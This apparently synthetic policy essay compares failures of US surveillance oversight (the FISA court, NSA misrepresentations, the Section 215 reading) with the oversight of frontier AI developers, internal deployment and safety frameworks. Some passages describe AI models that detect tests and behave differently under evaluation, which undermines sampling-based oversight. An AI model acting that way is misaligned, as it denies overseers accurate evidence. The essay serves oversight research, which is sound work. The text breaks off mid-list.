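# What the failures of intelligence oversight suggest for overseeing frontier AI developers

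## Secret surveillance oversight and AI oversight: how each works

In intelligence oversight, judges, legislators, auditors and independent boards check a government's secret services from the outside. The modern American system began in 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, had exposed decades of spying on activists and political opponents. AI oversight is much newer. Regulators, government institutes and outside evaluators examine the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the main American and European rules took effect only in 2025 or later.

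Overseers of secret surveillance and of AI developers both work largely under confidentiality and learn most of what they know from the organization they are checking. Court opinions, audits and leaks now show how this arrangement worked for surveillance over some fifty years. AI oversight has hardly any record yet, so the question is what the surveillance record predicts for AI overseers and which of the fixes that Congress and the courts tried would carry over.

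### Who checks American surveillance

The central body is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, which sits in secret and hears most applications from the government alone. Under the original 1978 procedure, the government must show the court probable cause to believe that a particular target is a foreign power or an agent of one. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush bypassed this procedure by authorizing secret warrantless collection of messages between suspected foreign terrorists and people in the United States. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice and a critic of the current law, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that journalists then exposed the program, the FISA court balked at approving it, and Congress loosened the statute in 2007 and again in 2008.

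The 2008 change created Section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under the older procedure of individual probable-cause orders.

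Congress oversees surveillance through its intelligence and judiciary committees, which receive reports on violations twice a year. A 2024 reform law also lets certain members and staff attend the FISA court's proceedings, though the staff of PCLOB, a review board, describe that attendance as limited. The committees have leverage over the law itself because Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance program, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

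Other checks are inside the executive branch. An inspector general audits an agency from within and receives complaints. The 2024 law required the Justice Department's inspector general to report to Congress on how the FBI searches Section 702 data. Each agency also polices its own staff, and lawyers at the Justice Department and ODNI check the agencies' work. These offices are easier to remove than a court. Mother Jones reported that in 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored for Section 702 abuses.

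The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs and publishes what it can. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but in April 2026 it had only one member. Its staff still issued a report on Section 702 as Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the staff did so under a "Sub-Quorum Policy". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposed relying on the staff report, pointed out that a federal district court had by then ruled the firing of other members unlawful and that the government had appealed.

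### One Section 702 approval, from application to audit

Every year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must ask the FISA court to reapprove the program. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing approvals remain in effect until they expire. The most recent approval reportedly dates from March 2026, so the same rules still govern collection.

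The newest category of collection, international drug trafficking, illustrates the procedure. In April 2024 Congress expanded the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths. The government then applied to the court. An application contains a certification describing the type of intelligence sought, sworn statements from the heads of the agencies that will receive it, and three sets of rules. Targeting procedures govern whose communications an agency may collect. Minimization procedures limit what it may keep, use and share, especially about Americans. Querying procedures govern searches of what it has already collected.

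On February 20, 2025, the court declined to approve the package. It found the package generally lawful but wanted the minimization and querying rules of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to state a stricter test for Americans. Information about Americans must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, while information about foreigners need only relate to one. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them on April 9. This review is a real but narrow check. The judges read the rules closely enough to require changes, but Goitein stresses that they have no role in approving individual targets. Their approval also did not make the collection harmless to Americans. By her account, the court acknowledged that the drug category would probably bring in more of Americans' communications.

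The court can now also appoint an amicus, a cleared outside lawyer or expert who gives a view other than the government's. According to PCLOB staff, amici must now take part in every yearly Section 702 proceeding.

Collection starts with a selector, such as a phone number or an e-mail address. For each one, an analyst must explain in writing why the user is probably a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence of an approved kind. In "downstream" collection, the agency gives the selector to a US provider, which must turn over communications to and from it. In "upstream" collection, equipment scans Internet backbone traffic for the selector after a filter has tried to remove purely domestic messages, though the filter misses some. The last total the government published was for 2011, when it collected more than 250 million Internet transactions. Extrapolating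 from the growth in targets, Goitein estimates that the yearly figure is now closer to a billion.

These databases also contain communications from Americans who write to foreign targets. An agency can search the data it already holds, for example for an American's name, without a warrant. Such a search, called a query, must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The FBI does not get the drug-related data for its own analysis, but it receives other Section 702 material and must follow extra rules when searching it. Its staff must opt in to searching the data, write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American. In 2025 the FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans, up from 5,518 the year before.

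The last step is the audit. Justice Department lawyers review each NSA targeting decision and must audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days. According to ODNI, every "identified" incident of noncompliance goes to the court and to Congress, but the people who identify the incidents work for the government. The court can then order an agency to delete data, and it can limit or end the government's authority.

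### Who checks AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, which describes the model capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Some laws now require them, but each company still writes its own thresholds.

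Most outside testing happens through pre-deployment access, meaning access to a model before its public release. In the United States the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) described its evaluations as voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. A few developers have also promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to internal material.

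The binding rules are recent, and several are still arriving:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state a confidential summary every quarter of the risks from their own internal use of models.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes nearly the same duties with a 72-hour deadline for incidents and a register of developers, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).
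- Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier AI.
- The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out in detail how the developers that sign it are to comply.

In September 2025, U.S. senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves. Executive Order 14409 concerns classified government testing of unreleased models.

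Neither the California nor the New York law requires anything like the FISA court's yearly approval. A developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, but it does not need a regulator's approval. The laws most closely resemble the later stage of surveillance oversight, in which the overseer reads reports about what has already happened.

### Four suspected causes of failure

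Critics of surveillance oversight tend to blame a few recurring weaknesses. Four have obvious counterparts in AI, and it helps to consider them separately because fixing one may not fix another.

Information asymmetry means the overseen party knows far more about its own conduct than the overseer does. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, because no judge can watch every analyst. It causes oversight to fail when the overseer lacks facts that would have changed its decision.

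Under self-reporting, the overseer learns of violations mainly because the violator discloses them. A regulator could station inspectors in a company and learn a great deal about its work, but still let the company decide what counts as a reportable incident. Even honest reports can miss violations if nobody inside the company was looking for them.

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It can happen without corruption. Goitein complains that the 2024 law tilted the choice of amici toward former government personnel, who may be excellent lawyers but still see the program as their old colleagues do. In AI, the worry is that an evaluator who needs a developer's goodwill to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Showing that any evaluator acted on that motive would require evidence of softened findings.

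Technical opacity means that the overseer has the records but cannot work out what the system does. In surveillance, a judge can read a description of the filter on upstream collection without being able to tell how many domestic messages get through. AI systems may be more opaque still. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes company systems that call on other AI systems, modify code those systems depend on and launch training runs, which makes it hard even to say where "the system" ends. More disclosure alone would not solve this problem.

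### Internal deployment: not knowing what to ask for

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before releasing it or without ever doing so. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced models internally first, since a company that can automate its own research gains a lead over rivals and has little reason to sell them the same tool. There was already an example in August 2025, when, as AI Frontiers noted, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

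A model in internal use can differ substantially from the product the public later sees. Kwon and Casper point to "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request, and to permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code. Regulators can also learn about a released model without the developer's cooperation, because users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but they have almost no such evidence about an internal model.

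So far, the law only partly covers models used inside the company that developed them. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and add separate duties for models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, a term neither statute defines. Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act probably covers most internal use, but a developer owes detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly get the safety framework, a high-level description of company processes.

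Suppose that a developer assesses an internal model in January. Through February, its engineers train the model further every day, connect it to more tools and let it direct other models. Each change is too small to report under the developer's own criteria. In March, the developer sends the regulator its quarterly summary. Kwon and Casper, who use a similar case, observe that the statutes require a summary but not the underlying test results, and give the regulator no independent way to verify it. The summary could be accurate and still leave the regulator knowing little about how the model has changed.

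A power to demand documents does not solve this, because someone has to know which documents to demand. The federal bill is the clearest example. It would oblige developers to hand over code and models on request, but officials would have to know that a company had a powerful internal model before they could request it. The bill's ban on noncompliant deployment would apply only once the model left the company's custody. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because regulators need the information to establish the jurisdiction that would let them compel it.

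New York's register will partly solve that circular problem, since developers will have to identify themselves. Incident reports will also help, and the regulator can at least ask about a puzzling summary. But before collection begins under Section 702, the FISA court learns from the application what kind of intelligence the agencies want, which agencies will receive it and what rules they propose to follow. New York's regulator will have a list of companies and whatever those companies choose to put in their summaries.

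## A court that misunderstood the systems it supervised

The FISA court receives a description of each program before collection begins, which gives it an advantage over an AI regulator only if the description is accurate. Between 2004 and 2011, the court approved three large collection programs based on descriptions that turned out to be inaccurate.

Congress did not design the court to evaluate complex technical systems. From 1978 to 2001, the court mostly decided whether the government could watch a particular target. It issued more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion in that period (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). In 2004 the Justice Department began bringing bulk collection programs under the court's authority, and Section 702 followed in 2008. Judges now had to understand how computer systems selected, stored and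 searched millions of records, and they depended on the government to explain how those systems worked.

### The alert list

In May 2006, the court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA daily records of calls, based on a secret interpretation of what is "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The court accepted this because the NSA promised to search the records sparingly. An analyst could look up a phone number only if specific facts supported a reasonable suspicion that it had ties to a terrorist organization.

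An automated process broke this rule from the start. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day its computers compared the whole list with the incoming records and notified the analysts of any matches. The suspicion standard limited only what the analysts could do next. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard on January 15, 2009. The NSA therefore had no right to run the other 89 percent against the records.

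The court did not know this because the NSA had told it the opposite. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the standard. It submitted similar descriptions with every later report through December 2008. According to the US government's *Memorandum of US* (2009), the problem surfaced after Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on January 9, 2009, and followed up the same day. Six days later the government notified the court.

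The NSA explained that some of its staff had believed the rule covered only "archived" data, meaning records already in certain databases, and not records on their way in. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA could then escape the rule by choosing where to store the data. The agency lawyer who drafted the 2006 description had asked colleagues to check that it was true, and nobody who knew the program corrected it. The NSA also admitted that in August 2006 no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton saw little sign of improvement by February 2009, when an internal review found that a second automated tool had been running unapproved numbers since the program began.

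Some analysts did not understand the system either. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the phone records. Two analysts then used another 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009.

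Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital, but he barred the NSA from searching the data without the court's permission in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. To regain regular access, the agency had to finish a full review of its systems and swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked. He also wanted better evidence that the program was useful. After nearly three years, the government had pointed to 275 reports sent to the FBI and three preliminary investigations.

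Donohue cites an opinion from November 2009, when the court learned that the NSA had sent search results to an e-mail list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

### Domestic messages in upstream collection

In May 2011 the government told the court in a letter that upstream collection, the scanning of Internet backbone traffic under Section 702, acquired whole "transactions". The judges had understood that it picked out individual messages to, from or about a target. A transaction is a set of data packets that a device on the Internet reads as a unit. It may contain a single e-mail, or it may contain many, as when a webmail service loads a user's inbox. A transaction with many messages is called a multi-communication transaction. If one of those messages mentioned a target's e-mail address, the NSA acquired them all, including messages between people with no connection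 to the target.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, written by Judge John Bates, explains how wholly domestic messages got past the NSA's filters. The court had believed this would happen only in theoretical cases. But an e-mail travels in several legs, and the data on each leg may show only the Internet addresses at the two ends of that leg, so a message from Ohio to Texas that passes through a foreign server can look international. The equipment also often could not tell that a transaction contained several messages, let alone identify the parties to each one. Bates pointed out that the filters were working as the NSA had designed them.

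The government had said that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection. Bates kept asking questions through the summer, and the NSA eventually reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million upstream transactions it had collected in the first half of 2011. About a tenth of the sample, 5,081 transactions, were bundles, and ten of those contained at least one wholly domestic message. From this, the NSA estimated that it had acquired between 996 and 4,965 bundles containing wholly domestic messages in those six months, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

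That left the other nine-tenths of the sample. The reviewers had set aside every transaction with just one message without checking whether that message was domestic. When the court objected, the NSA looked again but gave no estimate. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common there than among the bundles. Bates took this as a ceiling and did the arithmetic himself:

- Ten bundles out of 5,081 is 0.197 percent.
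- Ninety percent of 13.25 million transactions is 11.925 million single messages.
- Applying the first figure to the second gives about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

Bates's finding that the NSA probably collected "tens of thousands" of domestic messages a year thus rests mostly on an upper limit. The sample directly supports a figure in the thousands. The total also depended on how to count 224 bundles that the reviewers could not classify, which represented between 97,000 and 140,000 bundles a year in the full collection. The NSA asked the court to presume that none of them contained a domestic message. Bates agreed that the number was probably small but would not set it at zero.

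Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling bundles fell short of both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major program. The earlier two concerned the alert list and the bulk collection of Internet communications records, in which the NSA had collected unauthorized data since 2004 and noticed only after a full internal review in August 2009. Lawfare, a national security law site, observed that Bates credited the government with disclosing the upstream error despite using such a harsh term for it.

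### Undisclosed reviews in 2016

The government won approval for upstream collection later in 2011 by accepting stricter rules, including a ban on analysts searching upstream data for known Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers. On October 24, 2016, two days before the court was due to rule on the next yearly approval, the government disclosed that analysts had broken the ban far more often than it had told the court.

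The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had already been reviewing these searches, but the government had not mentioned the reviews at a hearing on October 4. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the omission on an institutional "lack of candor", a phrase she repeated in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). According to emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations*, a blog post that criticizes both the agency and the judge, the NSA took ten months to inform the court.

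If the NSA had been more candid, the court would have learned of the problem sooner, but the agency itself still did not know how big it was. The NSA attributed the searches mainly to human error, but some of its tools searched upstream data by default unless an analyst remembered to opt out. It had chosen the safer default for phone records in 2008. Its internal reviews also left out systems that did not connect to its tool for auditing searches, and by mid-March 2017 it had still not identified every system that held upstream data.

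The government then limited upstream collection to messages to or from a target, ending the collection of messages that were merely "about" one. The NSA could still take a bundle, but only if the target was a party to every message in it. This removed the bundles that had worried the court most, so Collyer let the government lift the search ban that analysts had been breaking.

### Deception, ignorance or missing expertise

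The NSA gave the court false information in 2006 and kept doing so for more than two years. Walton called the statements material misrepresentations, though he did not find that anyone had lied. But his order shows that parts of the agency knew what the alert list did, because NSA lawyers had signed off on running unapproved numbers. The 2016 episode looks worse because officials left out reviews that bore directly on what the judge had to decide.

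Honesty alone would not have fixed the other problems. The 31 analysts did not know they were making the searches, so they could not have reported them. In its reports on Internet records, the NSA assured the court for years that it was collecting only authorized data, but its own review later proved this wrong. In the alert list case, nobody at the agency seems to have known both how the system worked and what the NSA had told the court. Its lawyers and signals intelligence staff used the same words to mean different things without realizing it.

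The court's lack of technical staff mattered most for upstream collection. Someone who understood how data crosses a network might have asked in 2008 how the equipment separated one e-mail from the traffic around it. That expert would have had little reason to question the 2006 report on the alert list, which was clear and internally consistent. The court also did not use all the help available to it. An emptywheel post supported senators who wanted to give the court its own technical experts, but criticized Collyer for declining to seek outside help in 2017, when the law already allowed it.

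### What would have caught the errors

The judges did see some of the systems they supervised. emptywheel's *John Bates Intervened in the Phone Dragnet Problems* describes a demonstration for Walton, Bates and a third judge in September 2009, apparently at the NSA. The agency presented it as part of a live operation against a possible threat to the United States. Two years later, Bates learned that he had misunderstood upstream collection. The demonstration covered a different program, so it could hardly have prevented that misunderstanding. Still, the NSA chose what the judges saw, and showing them a current threat could influence how they viewed questions about compliance.

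Direct access would have been far more useful if it had let an outsider choose what to inspect. Without understanding the software, an inspector could have picked five numbers at random from the alert list in January 2009 and asked for the written justification for each. Only 10.8 percent of the list qualified, so the chance that all five would have passed was less than 1 in 60,000.

Upstream collection was harder to sample. At the rates the NSA later found, a random sample of 1,000 transactions would have contained about 100 bundles, which would have shown the court that it misunderstood the program. But there was roughly an 80 percent chance that none of them would have contained a wholly domestic message. Analysts normally saw only what their searches retrieved, so the NSA's statement that it had never found a domestic message was weak evidence that there were none.

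Sampling also fails when the inspector has an incomplete list of what to sample. In 2016, a random sample from the NSA's audit tool would have missed every search on a system not connected to that tool. In 2009, the agency itself discovered the second automated tool only through an end-to-end review of its infrastructure. Engineers with access and the freedom to choose their own samples would probably have caught most of these errors years earlier, but someone would first have had to make an inventory of the systems.

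### When the system is a model

Some AI oversight bodies already have some of the expertise that the FISA court lacked. UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests on models, whereas the court relied on the NSA to examine the agency's own systems. State officials who read a developer's quarterly summary are closer to the court's position in 2006, when it had a clear description but could not check it.

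Frontier models are harder to understand than the NSA's systems were. Engineers designed the NSA's systems, and although knowledge of them was scattered among people who had not shared it, a determined review could establish within months what the systems did. Nobody designs a frontier model's behavior in the same way. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Developers cannot tell from the weights how the model will act in a new situation, so some of what an overseer needs to know is not yet known to anyone.

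Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure becomes less useful as the gap grows between what a system can do and what its overseers can evaluate. His example of a small gap is COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It performs about as well as untrained volunteers, and the main obstacle to checking it is a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose its method would largely solve the problem. The gap is large for recent models, which can detect that someone is testing them and change their behavior. Rost contends that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not resolve this. He expects the problem to be even worse when an AI system takes part in the process meant to govern it.

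Sampling worked for Bates, but it is less reliable when a model can recognize tests. The 50,440 transactions in the NSA's sample did not change when someone examined them, so they could represent the other 13 million. An AI evaluation is also a sample, with a limited set of test tasks representing everything users will later ask of the model. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, adding more tests only measures its behavior under test more precisely.

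Even a cooperative model can be hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 it published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on a scoring choice, and did not consider the figures robust. Bates faced a similar problem with the 224 unclassifiable bundles, but he could see what the NSA wanted to assume and reject it. An AI regulator who receives only a single figure cannot do that, so disclosing the scoring rules and the results under each alternative would help a great deal.

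That is one reason to doubt the strongest version of Rost's argument. His evidence is also thin. He alone rated the six governance arrangements, one of which is an analogy to nuclear inspection. He also acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from the effect of weaker institutions. For example, voluntary company commitments cover some of the most capable models, but they would be weak even if the models were simple. Rost says it would count against his theory if ordinary disclosure could remove the opacity of a highly capable system. Internal deployment comes close to such a case, because a regulator may not know which models a company is running or what permissions they have, but the company knows and could disclose it.

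The remedies that would have worked on the NSA should therefore work for questions about a developer's conduct. An inspector could choose a week at random, pull the logs of an internal model, and check what it had access to and whether engineers ran the safety tests the company reported. Logs of ordinary work also partly avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, since they record what the model did when it wasn't being tested. As at the NSA, the inspector would need to know that the logs were complete.

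Bates could not define in advance what the NSA would collect, because Internet companies kept changing their services. An overseer of AI developers would have more trouble predicting what a model will do next. After a developer retrains its model, last month's logs can be a poor guide to this month's behavior. More engineers would help the overseer notice the change, but they could not be sure of predicting its effects.

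The surveillance cases contain a fallback for when an overseer cannot verify what a system does. Walton restricted access to the phone records until the NSA showed that its fixes worked, and in 2017 the government gave up a category of collection that it could not reliably control. Neither step required anyone to understand the system completely. The closest equivalent in AI would be to deny a model a permission, such as the ability to change the company's own code, until the developer showed that granting it was safe.

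## Secret legal readings and rewritten safety commitments

The NSA's alert list broke a rule that the FISA court had written for the phone records program. For seven years, almost nobody outside the government could ask whether the program itself was lawful, because the government and the court kept secret how they interpreted one word in the public statute. AI companies also publish rules in their safety frameworks and decide for themselves what those rules require.

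### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the FISA court to order a business to hand over records for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress tightened the provision by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Most readers would have taken this to mean records such as a suspect's hotel bill or car rental.

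The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the program under Section 215 instead. Its reasoning ran roughly like this:

1. Terrorists use phones, so the phone companies' records include some that are relevant to terrorism investigations.
2. Investigators cannot pick those records out in advance. They start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts, which may lead to people nobody suspected and to calls made years earlier.
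3. Following contacts in this way works only if the NSA already has a complete set of records.
4. Since investigators need the complete set to find the relevant records, the complete set is itself relevant.

The fourth step is the contentious one. A record usually qualifies only if it bears on an investigation itself, but the government's test also included records with no bearing on any investigation because they belonged to a useful database.

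The court agreed, but it issued no opinion explaining why. According to PCLOB, the application relied heavily on a secret 2004 FISA court opinion that had approved bulk collection of Internet records under a different provision. Judges then renewed the phone order about every 90 days. On August 29, 2013, Judge Claire Eagan issued the first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the program. The press had revealed the program twelve weeks earlier, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

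Defenders of the program often cited the court's repeated approval as proof that it was lawful. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argued that this history undermines that defense. The ACLU's argument has merit because dozens of renewals may not be dozens of independent judgments. A judge who renews an order without giving reasons may simply be trusting the previous judge.

Some members of Congress knew about the reading but could not describe it publicly. In May 2011, Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not say which words he meant. Congress extended Section 215 for four more years.

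### The government's best case

The government had plausible arguments for its reading. Courts already interpreted "relevant" broadly. A grand jury investigating a possible crime can demand a large batch of business records even if only a few turn out to matter, and Congress had tied Section 215 to what a grand jury could obtain. The government also had a real need for a complete set, because a request limited to known suspects might miss a three-year-old call that was the only link between a plotter and an unknown associate. The Supreme Court had held in 1979 that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, and the FISA court's limits on searches were supposed to keep analysts away from nearly all of the records.

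The government also had a reason to keep this interpretation secret, because announcing that "relevant" covered everyone's phone records would have told terrorist groups what the NSA was collecting. Usually, governments can publish a legal interpretation without revealing the operation that relies on it.

Finally, the government argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation of Section 215 by extending the law in 2010 and 2011. The administration had prepared classified papers describing the program for lawmakers before those votes, and courts often presume that lawmakers who reenact a statute unchanged accept its established interpretation.

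This last argument is the weakest. The House Intelligence Committee did not circulate the 2011 paper to the rest of the House, so some members voted without it. In January 2014 a majority of PCLOB concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The board said that accepting the argument about Congress would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is and to hold representatives accountable for it (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

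The rest of the defense fared better in public. A federal district judge in New York heard the ACLU's objections in open court and upheld the program in December 2013. Open proceedings let the losing side appeal, but they did not guarantee that a judge would reject the government's reading.

### *ACLU v. Clapper*

On May 7, 2015, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, unanimously reversed that decision. Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) rejected the fourth step of the government's argument. Even a broad grand jury subpoena is limited by the subject of the investigation, which determines what is relevant. The law firm ZwillGen explained that the court found no such limit here, because the government claimed only that the records might help the NSA identify relevant information at some unknown future time, not that they were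 relevant to any specific inquiry.

The orders also covered calls that nobody had made yet. The EFF, a digital rights group, highlighted the court's observation that no grand jury subpoena had ever done that. The Intercept (2015) reported that Lynch called the government's interpretation "unprecedented and unwarranted". His most persuasive point was a warning, quoted by the ACLU, that the same reasoning would let the government store Americans' financial, medical and e-mail metadata in bulk. A database of bank transfers would be just as useful for tracing unknown associates, so an argument based on usefulness sets no obvious limit on what the government could collect.

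The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and it did not order the NSA to stop. Judge Robert Sack wrote in his concurrence in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by changing the statute. Less than a month later, Congress instead passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215.

The ACLU sued within a week of the first news story and won in less than two years. By then, the court's order had been in place for nine years.

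### Published changes to safety promises

An AI company can change what its safety framework requires by publishing a new version or by adopting an undisclosed interpretation of the existing text. Critics may also accuse the company of breaking its rules, and the company may deny it. Of these three situations, only the undisclosed interpretation closely resembles secret law. People may object when a company publishes a weaker rule, but they know what the rule is.

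The best-known published change is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first issued in September 2023 and matched levels of dangerous capability with required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

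Anthropic gave its reasons openly. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive also said unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is plausible, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage.

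Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Whether they are right depends on what the company had promised. If it had promised to pause under certain conditions, then removing the promise before those conditions arrived defeated its purpose. If it had only promised to follow whatever version was current, it was free to amend the policy. In either case, the change was not secret.

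Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports, rules for outside review and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. The company published three more versions by the end of May 2026. Its version list links to a marked-up comparison for each of those three but not for version 3.0, the largest change, so readers had to compare the documents themselves to see exactly what had been removed.

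OpenAI also made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that creates a new kind of threat. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back up that claim.

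Fortune (2025) reported that the update could allow OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That somewhat overstates the text, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards but not abandon them. The clause also differs from a secret interpretation because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, although it alone decides whether the conditions for one are met.

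A less conspicuous passage gives OpenAI more discretion. In any ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk" from models other companies have already released. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect the decision even if OpenAI makes no formal adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may summarize or redact it.

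### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, the 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself acting harmfully without a malicious user.

Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

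OpenAI had set out its defense on release day, in a note deep inside the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

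The framework gives OpenAI's position some support, because its description of the risk from High cyber capability mentions danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The ambiguity also predates the accusation. In April 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably".

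Still, the Midas Project has the better reading. The condition about autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards beside it. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate. That suggests OpenAI should have made this claim in a formal safeguards report, and it concedes in the system card that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report.

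The facts about autonomy were also uncertain. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. Outside testing pointed both ways:

- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.
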